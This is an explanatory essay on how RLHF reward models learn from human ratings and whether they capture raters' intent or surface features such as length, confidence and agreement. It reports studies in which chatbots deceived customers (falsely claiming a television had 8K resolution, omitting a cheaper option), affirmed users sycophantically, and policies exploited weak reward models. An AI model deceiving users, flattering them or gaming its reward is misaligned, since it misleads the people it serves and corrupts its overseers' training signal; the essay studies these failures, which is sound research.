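# Do reward models track what raters meant or the surface of their words?

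## What does a reward model learn from a rating?

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good the answer is. AI developers fit it to people's ratings of earlier answers. They then train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce answers with high scores. Training involves far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them in place of human raters. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is usually called the policy.

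A rating should reflect something about the answer, such as whether it is true or helpful. But people's ratings also vary with length, tone and phrasing, so a reward model that predicts ratings well could be tracking truth and helpfulness, these surface features, or some mixture of them.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a language model gives two answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" and a rater has to choose one. The correct answer is about 70 °C, because air pressure there is about a third of its value at sea level. Answer A is a single line saying that it's probably around 70 °C, varying a little with the weather. Answer B confidently explains the physics of boiling in three paragraphs but gives the figure as 100 °C.

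Developers ask raters to compare answers because picking between existing answers is easier than writing a perfect one, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for this in its early work. Almost every developer, though, trains only on which answer the rater chose. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at scale.

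To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.1 more than B, then σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about three times in four. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

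Lambert explains the fitting in *Lecture 2* of the same course. The reward model starts as an ordinary language model, and developers add a final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, the training error is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the model currently scores A 1.1 higher than B. The error is only 0.29 if the rater chose A. If the rater chose B, it is 1.39, and the training step raises B's score relative to A's. After many thousands of pairs, the scores predict most of the choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2* that the rankings can also come from automatic checks or other language models instead of human raters.

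The reward model then scores answers written by the policy, the model being trained. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal end point: the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and β is 1. If B scores 1.1 higher, the trained policy will produce it about three times as often as A. If B scores 2.2 higher, the policy will produce it about nine times as often. The size of a score gap therefore matters as well as its direction, and two reward models that rank every pair of answers alike can still lead to different policies.

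### Where developers use reward models in 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside learned reward models. Where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that has to pass tests, they mostly reward the result directly. For open-ended tasks, they can also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language-model judge marks one at a time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this approach depends heavily on the quality of the person or model doing the marking.

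*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, uses a learned reward model only in the last of its eight stages, after training in mathematics, coding, web search and other areas. Chang and colleagues put it last because a learned reward is especially easy to game, and this order shortens the time the model spends optimising against it. The model's win rate on a creative writing test still rose from 38.6% to 53.0% during that stage. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also has RLHF as a separate stage after training on checkable tasks.

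Some newer reward models are generative, which means they write out a comparison before giving any number. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. NVIDIA prefers this type because, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it generalises better than the Bradley–Terry type and is harder to game. But NVIDIA trains it by rewarding agreement with recorded preferences, so it still depends on ratings. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also reports that substantial failures remain, and that more capable policies are better at exploiting a weaker reward model.

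*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the classic design. It drops reward models that output only a number and instead has the policy itself act as a generative judge, with rubrics and a small set of human annotations. It is hard to tell how common such arrangements are. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in several other production systems, including Kimi K2 and GLM-5, but they are often only partly documented.

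A reward can also encourage behavior nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the company's models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI calls it only a "reward signal", so it may not have been a model fitted to people's ratings, but the problem of encouraging unwanted behavior is the same either way.

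### What a label leaves open

A label records which answer won. It does not record why, and this is where surface features (properties of the wording or layout, such as length or hedging) get their chance. Imagine a training set in which the winning answer is always both right and long, and the losing answer both wrong and short. Suppose also that raters pick the winner three times in four. At least three scoring rules fit these labels equally well, and they part company over Everest:

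| Scoring rule | Prediction on the training pairs | Prediction for Everest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points for being right | 75% for the right, long answer | 75% for A |
| 1.1 points for being long | 75% for the right, long answer | 75% for B |
| 0.55 points for each | 75% for the right, long answer | 50%, a toss-up |

More pairs of the same kind would change nothing. In real data, some pairs will set correctness against length, but the problem remains. Lamparth and colleagues write that many reward functions explain the same preferences whatever the sample size, and that a spurious feature can be impossible to tell from a relevant one. A spurious feature predicts the label but makes no difference to true quality once the other features are held fixed. A reward model starts as a language model that already encodes a good deal about altitude and boiling, which may well tilt it towards correctness,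 but the labels don't guarantee this.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), which deals with sequences of actions rather than written answers, presents a causal diagram of learning from preferences. The learner can observe neither the true reward nor the noise in the rater's choice. One version of the diagram includes nuisance variables that have no effect on the true reward. In another, the true reward depends on features the learner cannot observe. The Everest example resembles the second version, because the reward model can use the length of an answer, but whether 70 °C is right depends on the mountain.

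The labels also don't show how carefully the rater was reading. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the rater's attention times the difference in value they would see on reflection, plus a default, which is a pull towards one answer that operates without reflection. Suppose three in four raters choose B, which is a log-odds of about 1.1. They may have read with full attention and no default, and value B more by 1.1. Or they may have read with a tenth of their attention and a default of 1.2 towards B, the longer answer, when on reflection they would value A more by a full point (0.1 × (−1) + 1.2 = 1.1). Both cases produce the same labels. The paper proves that comparisons alone cannot separate attention, value and default, even with a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind. Separating them requires another kind of evidence or an assumption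 about how raters behave.

Comparisons also leave the zero point of the scores undetermined for each prompt (the question or instruction being answered). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same number to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change any of the predicted choices. Scores of −2 for A and −3.1 for B are therefore equivalent to scores of 50 and 48.9. When Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over three public datasets, the answers raters had chosen in one dataset averaged −4.23, while the answers raters had rejected in another averaged 12.08. The two sets of scores have no common zero, so this difference is not evidence that the rejected answers were better. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect the answers.

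The missing constant does little harm to the policy, because it cancels out when training compares answers to the same prompt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplies the constant by adding information about single responses, which determines both the level of the score and the spread around it. Even with its zero point fixed, the score does not explain why a rater gave a particular rating.

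All this assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula holds, but the formula is a simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that one number captures a preference, that preferences are never circular, and that it doesn't matter who is rating. Raters often violate these assumptions. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, which seems about right.

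### From the outcome to the policy

Between the fact about Everest and the behaviour of a trained chatbot there is a chain of steps:

outcome → rater's belief about it → judgment → label → score → policy

The outcome is the state of the world that the rating should reflect, in this case that the reader learns water boils at about 70 °C at that altitude. The rater has some belief about this, and may well remember from school that water boils at 100 °C but forget that this is only true at sea level. The judgment is what the rater thinks of the two answers, given that belief and whatever else about them made an impression. The label records only which answer the rater preferred. The reward model learns to score answers from many such labels, and the policy learns its behavior from those scores.

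Training a reward model on ratings can go wrong in two ways. First, the rater may pick the wrong answer, B, so the label is wrong before the model is trained on it. How often raters do this is a question for experiments. Second, the rater may pick the right answer, but the model may learn to reward something other than the rater's reason for choosing it. For example, the rater may have looked up the boiling point and picked A because it was correct, but if A is also shorter, the reward model may learn to give short answers higher scores.

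The two gaps have different remedies. Better-informed raters would narrow the gap between outcome and label, but could leave the gap between raters' reasons and what the reward model learns as wide as before. A reward model that reproduced its raters' reasons perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, such as one they learned at school. A rater can also choose the right label for a poor reason, as when a tired rater picks A because it is quicker to read. Counting how often labels agree with the truth would miss that case.

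Whether a score follows what raters *meant* depends on the sense of the word. It can refer to the outcome the rating was for, the criteria raters would state if asked ("I chose the more accurate one"), or the impression they actually had, perhaps that B sounded like somebody who knew. Suppose a rater who sincerely puts accuracy first picks B because of its confident tone. A reward model that gives B the higher score has followed the rater's impression, but it has gone against the rater's own criterion and favored the wrong answer about Everest.

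The developer usually sets some of the stated criteria in written instructions to raters. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI gave raters pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Lambert considers it an open question whether raters follow such instructions or their own values. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies normally keep both the instructions and the labels private.

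## Do ratings follow the outcomes they are meant to judge?

To find out how often labels are wrong before a reward model learns from them, researchers need to know both how people rated an answer and how things turned out for someone who used it. Ordinary preference data contains only the ratings, but a few studies have collected both.

### Choosing a plan and using it

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people use an interface called Planorama to answer 300 questions with step-by-step plans. Half were maths word problems and half were trivia questions that required linking several facts. A language model wrote two plans for each question, which gave guidance without revealing the answer. Most participants first picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then received one of the two at random, regardless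 of their choice, and had three minutes to solve the question with a calculator or a web search. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

A plan's average success rate would be a poor measure of its helpfulness, because a plan that happened to go to strong participants would look better than it was. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the skill of the people taking the exam at the same time. They treated each combination of a question and a plan as one exam item:

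P(correct on the first try) = σ(γ(θ − β))

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the item, and γ is how sharply the item separates strong participants from weak ones. If γ is 1, a person with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1. Another equation covers speed, using correct answers only:

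expected log(time) = μ + γ(β − θ)

Both equations use the same underlying difficulty, β, so a plan looks easier if people succeed with it more often or finish sooner. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so any difference in difficulty must come from the plans. The plan with the lower β counts as more helpful.

The table gives the share of questions on which each method picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would score 50%, and ties count as half.

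| How the plan was chosen | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help people more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models (range) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| A GPT-4o agent's own results with each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 150 questions in each subject, somebody guessing at random could easily score from 42% to 58%, so the participants' results are compatible with no ability to spot the better plan. The measure of helpfulness is also noisy, because only eight or nine people tried each plan on average. Some plans will therefore have the wrong label, which pulls every figure in the table towards 50% and would keep even a perfect judge below 100%.

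People's accuracy and speed were about the same whether chance gave them the plan they had preferred or one they had not, a result that doesn't depend on those labels. If people knew what would help them, they should have done better with the plan they preferred. The result also counts against the idea that different people need different plans and that the majority vote hides good individual choices.

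In trivia, all six reward models agreed with participants' preferences (60% to 66% of the time) more often than with what helped them. In maths, two models agreed more with preferences, two agreed more with helpfulness and two agreed equally with both. The trivia results provide most of the support for Balepur and colleagues' conclusion that reward models predict preferences better than helpfulness.

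Simple surface features explain some of the preferences. The researchers ran regressions on five properties of each plan: the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap with the question's wording, the variety of vocabulary and the readability. Together they explained 12% of the variation in participants' preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and only 5% in trivia. The figures for the preferences of the reward models and GPT-4o were much higher, at 37% and 58%.

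Participants liked plans with fewer and shorter steps, and such plans did help in trivia. The models favored trivia plans with more steps, even though these helped less. Both people and models also favored trivia plans that repeated words from the question, but this repetition had no clear connection with success.

The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most participants preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked for the notable works of the director Andrew Stanton. People preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". Several typed that phrase into the search tool, which returned the page for *John Carter*. Accuracy was 67% with this plan and 100% with the other. It's hard to call this judgment shallow, since few people could have guessed what the search tool would return. In a basketball problem, most people preferred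 the familiar method of adding up the points for a whole season before dividing by the number of games. Only 30% succeeded that way, while everybody succeeded with the plan to calculate the points per game first.

### Rating before and after the outcome

Anyone who rates a plan before using it has to predict what will happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this is a weakness of RLHF in general, because the AI's answer can influence the prediction. They define a person's utility as the sum of what the person gains or loses after the conversation, with later gains and losses counting for less. They then distinguish two ways of estimating it:

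- **Foresight value** is the utility the person would expect, given what they believe after talking to the AI.
- **Hindsight value** is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts, where the AI's answer has no influence on the model's picture of the facts.

A chatbot can raise foresight value by giving better advice or by making people too optimistic. False optimism does nothing for hindsight value.

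Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature and wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot can see the full specifications of three products, while the customer has to ask. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For buying a product with the feature, it is the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid.

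In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, and its specifications did not mention resolution. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

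The researchers trained smaller chatbots on choices made by a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than by people. The model played the customer, chose between the service of two shops, and simulated what happened after the purchase. In the ordinary version, it judged the service straight after the conversation. In the version with "partial hindsight", it judged the service after the simulation showed whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

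With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a utility of −0.71, which means most customers were buying products they couldn't use. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, and utility was +0.18. These figures come from training against a learned reward model. Utility with immediate feedback still fell to −0.51 under direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so a good part of the problem was in the labels.

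The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. Utility still reached +0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model produced them. Simulated outcomes seem to help because the chatbot can't improve them by describing the product more favorably.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far unseen consequences can distort a comparison. If the rater sees N steps of what follows, the remaining steps can change the difference in utility by at most

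γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

In this formula, γ is the discount on later events (unrelated to the γ in item response theory), and r_max and r_min are the best and worst results possible in one step. If γ is 0.9 and results lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that, apart from random noise, raters judge the events they see by their true utility. Real people may not do this.

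The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person used one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
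|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

These ratings came from real people. The first row is the important one for reward models. Anyone who collected only the ratings in that row would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with utility.

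The training results still depend on a language model that simulates the rater. Liang and colleagues checked it by asking 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of only 85% or 90% would also produce ten out of ten quite often.

Ratings given in hindsight can also miss what a chatbot leaves out. In a scenario about dishwashers with adjustable racks, the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only a suitable model at $950, not another at $770, and the customer bought the more expensive one. Customers learned only about the product they had bought, so they had no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating for hiding a cheaper one. The researchers also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals everything, but it would often be impossible to provide outside a simulation.

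### Emotional support and personal advice

It is much harder to decide what counts as a good outcome when people ask for comfort. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, examined what supportive answers do, without measuring how people fared afterwards. They collected about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one in its default style, as a close friend and as a therapist. They then measured three kinds of behavior in the answers:

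- **Soothe**: comforting the person and acknowledging their feelings.
- **Reframe**: offering another way of looking at the situation.
- **Endorse**: agreeing with the person's account of what caused the problem or who was to blame.

Two other language models did most of this coding, and two clinically trained annotators checked a sample of 60 answers. The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default did. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

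Ordinary raters' helpfulness scores hardly reflected this difference. Ninety-four adults saw the three answers to one post and rated their helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. When asked directly whether an answer endorsed the person's view, the majority recognized only 18 of the 30 instances that both clinical annotators had marked. They rarely reported endorsement where both annotators found none.

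The result is suggestive, but with only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The two clinical annotators also agreed only moderately about endorsement (κ = 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the raters' misses may reflect a vague category. The average difference in behavior between the friend and the therapist was fairly small, which makes similar helpfulness ratings less surprising. Still, the study shows that a reward model trained on such ratings would get little information about whether an answer had taken sides.

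*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared replies that affirmed a person's behavior in a conflict with replies that did not, in two experiments with 1,604 participants. Participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality. They also became less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% when they imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and by 10% when they discussed one of their own. The experiments measured stated intentions and did not check whether participants later apologized.

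Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People consistently rated the affirming chatbot as more helpful, but its users reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small, and there was no difference in emotional well-being or in time spent with others. Still, people gave higher ratings to the chatbot associated with slightly less satisfying social interactions, an outcome the ratings did not measure.

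### Objections

One objection is that preferences matter in their own right. People may reasonably want a short plan or a pleasant chatbot, and Balepur and colleagues themselves warn against a paternalistic "eat your veggies" approach. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people who tried three chatbots wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice was not a mistake, but it is not evidence that the chatbot gave good advice.

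In a similar case, Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) told a chatbot to put accuracy above agreement. When a user who was wrong pressured it, it answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version. People who discussed policy questions with it found it less respectful and less satisfying. But the accuracy figures come from a separate test. The instruction may also have changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, and if it really was less respectful, the lower ratings were correct.

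This objection is weaker against Planorama and the shopping study. Planorama's participants were trying to predict which plan would help them, and a prediction can be wrong by the person's own standards. In the shopping study, people lowered their own ratings once they knew what they had bought.

The tasks are also narrow. Planorama used short questions with one correct answer, and the researchers checked both plans for quality, so many of the choices were close. The study also included checks in which one plan was clearly wrong, and only seven participants failed its attention checks, so people can spot a bad plan when the difference is large. The shopping task gave the chatbot facts that the customer couldn't see, which made it unusually easy to mislead the customer. We can't tell from these studies how often labels are wrong in an ordinary preference dataset, where many pairs may contain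 an obviously better answer.

But the same gap appears in other kinds of work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Students achieved an average of 4.8% of the possible improvement with the agreeable chatbot and 49.3% with the other. Yet after using both, they rated them as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The sample is small, and the researchers designed the chatbots to differ. *The RealHumanEval* (2024), a study of programmers working with seven coding models, also reports discrepancies between preferences and productivity.

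The most difficult objection is that choosing which outcome to measure is also a judgment. Planorama rewards speed and accuracy, but a student might prefer a slower plan that teaches more. Willingness to apologize is a good outcome only if the person has something to apologize for. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has been treated unfairly. In such cases, a difference between the rating and the outcome could mean that the researchers chose the wrong outcome.

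The choice of outcome measure matters more in some studies than in others. Balepur and colleagues got the same result when they defined helpfulness by accuracy alone, by time alone or by a simple average of the two. In the shopping study, the regret rate doesn't depend on the researchers' formula, because buyers decided for themselves whether to return the product. Emotional support has no comparable check yet, so the evidence that ratings miss what matters there is weaker.

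## What sways raters, and can they say what it was?

A rater who judges an answer before anyone has used it has only the answer to go on. Psychologists have long studied such judgments with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, explain that people infer a quality they can't observe from cues they can, as a forecaster infers tomorrow's weather from today's temperature. The model has one set of weights for how strongly each cue is related to the quality and another for how strongly it is related to the person's judgment, and the two sets can differ.

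In the Everest example, the quality is whether the answer is right. The rater can see that answer B is longer, sounds confident and explains some physics, while answer A includes the word "probably". These cues may be weak evidence of which answer is right, but a rater in a hurry may rely on them heavily. The 70 °C figure is also a cue, but it counts in A's favor only for raters who know about the effect of altitude.

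### Measuring a judge

Researchers usually fit two weighted sums of the same cues, one to predict the truth and one to predict the judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. R_e is how well the cues predict the truth, and R_s is how consistently the judge applies the same weights. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high when the judge relies on the right cues. C covers whatever both sums miss and is usually close to zero.

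Karelaia and Hogarth collected these figures for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, r was 0.55, G was 0.81, and R_e and R_s were each about 0.8. People were worse at relying on the right cues when a task had more cues: G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. A chatbot's answer has far more than three, although a weighted sum describes how people read prose less well than it describes how they read a table of numbers.

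### Confidence

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well a language model's hedging predicts its errors. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, a rater who always picked the more confident one, tossing a coin for ties, would pick the right one only 56% of the time. A sensible rater would therefore give confidence a small weight.

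The best-known evidence that raters give it a larger one comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The models it used are long out of date, but the study is mainly about the people who rated their output. Crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual mistakes and misrepresenting the source text. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

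The researchers then ran a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types had an effect. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual mistakes and misrepresentations lowered it much less. The regression counted only errors that crowdworkers had noticed, so if anything it probably overstates how much real factual errors lowered the scores.

Hosking and colleagues next used hidden instructions to change the style of the answers. In one, they told the model to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in another, to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, checked the answers for errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

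| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis and checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise in their column could be chance. The gap between the columns for assertive answers is too large to dismiss as chance.

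If the rise is real, assertive answers were wrong more often, but raters thought they were wrong less often. That seems to conflict with *Wrong with Confidence*, where unhedged answers were more often right. A likely explanation is that the models in that study hedged without being told to, so their confidence told readers more about accuracy than it does here, where an instruction set the tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

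Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, and complex language at 0.53. Neither correlation shows what caused what, since good answers may come across as more assertive.

Asking raters to score accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a model's answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Their low opinion of these answers seems to have affected how they judged unrelated criteria.

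Instructions have some effect. The overall scores of crowdworkers who had just gone through the list of errors followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen it.

Later findings about confidence are mostly consistent. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI's wrong contributions when none were hedged and 34% when researchers added hedges to only the wrong ones. Acceptance of correct contributions hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 hedges fell on correct contributions, and the effect on acceptance was no longer statistically significant.

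*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people giving advice to quiz-takers hedged about 40% more often than language models did. It suggests that the models' confident style may have made quiz-takers trust them more, but it did not test this by changing the style alone. It also notes that confidence can backfire when quiz-takers know the answer is wrong. This fits the lens model, because a reader who knows the fact has a much better cue than tone.

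### Agreement

The best experiments on agreement come from Cheng and colleagues' study of affirming chatbots, published in full in *Science* in March 2026. The full version adds a third preregistered experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. As before, participants considered either a real conflict of their own or an imagined one in which Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Across the experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

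People might rate affirming replies higher simply because they are friendlier, so one experiment varied manner separately, with some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Manner had no significant effect on rated quality, but affirmation did. In another experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. They rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but they preferred affirmation from either source.

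Participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they had been rating answers to train a reward model, they could have taught it to favor answers that side with the user while believing they were rewarding objectivity.

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral condition because they found that people often read "neutral" replies as affirming. It is therefore unclear whether people were rewarding agreement or punishing criticism. Naveed and Fain provide some evidence for punishment. Participants in their policy discussions rated a chatbot told to agree and flatter no higher than the default version, although they rated both as more respectful than the version that put accuracy first. The default was already quite agreeable, matching users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three benchmarks where 50%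 would be neutral. With only 200 people divided among four chatbots, their study could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

These participants were also judging advice about themselves, or imagining that they were. A paid rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question has less reason to want agreement, so the effect may well be smaller for paid raters.

### Reasons people give

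Raters' explanations of what swayed them can be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI answers. Four times per person, the researchers presented the answer the person had rejected as the one they had chosen. Thirty-nine people missed all four swaps, so at least 156 of the 200 swaps went unnoticed. Some people justified the answer they had rejected by citing its features. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they still remembered something of it. The participants had not seen the texts before, and people would presumably notice more often if they cared about the result.

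In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied how well people's stated preferences match their ratings, using PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Before talking to any model, participants reported how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them. They then wrote an opening prompt, received responses from up to four models, and rated each response from 1 to 100. After the conversation, they rated their favorite response on seven qualities and reported how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

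Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, which removes differences between people and between questions. They estimated the effect of each of twelve text features while holding fixed the other eleven, the model that wrote the answer, and the answer's position on the screen. Length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and phrases such as "as an AI". The initial survey had not asked about length, lists or refusals.

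This doesn't prove that raters were wrong to favor length. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and at that length a longer answer may be more useful. PRISM has no independent check of whether answers were correct. But people also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. That perception was almost unrelated to the density of numbers and names, which Chen and colleagues had chosen as a measure of informativeness.

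They then tested whether people who said a quality was important also gave it more weight in their ratings. The result depended on how they measured the quality:

| Measure of the quality | Example for presenting several viewpoints | Average link between priority and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.00 (standard error 0.09) |
| Mix of all twelve features, fitted to people's perceptions | Length, viewpoint phrases and other features combined | 0.33 (0.14) |
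| Other participants' perceptions of the model | How well others thought the model presented several viewpoints | 0.85 (0.23) |

The last column shows how much more weight a quality gets in a person's ratings when it ranks one standard deviation higher among that person's priorities. People who cared more about hearing several viewpoints gave higher ratings to models that other people had found good at presenting them, but they did not give extra points for viewpoint phrases.

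Models with a good reputation for one quality tend to have a good reputation for the others, so the link could just reflect general quality. But when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the reputation for a different quality, the average link fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct matches in the same kind of test. The reputations may still perform better partly because they average many people's opinions, which makes them less noisy than a word count for a single answer.

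People seem able to report which qualities they value, but these reports reveal little about the wording that makes an answer seem to have those qualities. A researcher who used only the text proxies might have concluded that people don't know what they want. The reasons people gave afterwards closely followed how well they thought the answer had done on the quality in question, and had almost no connection with the measured text features. Some of that agreement is expected, because people answered both sets of questions at the same time and in similar words.

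People's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length in their ratings, but their specific requests were more informative. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. However, requests in the same conversation showed no detectable link with the weight given to length, and the search found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified.

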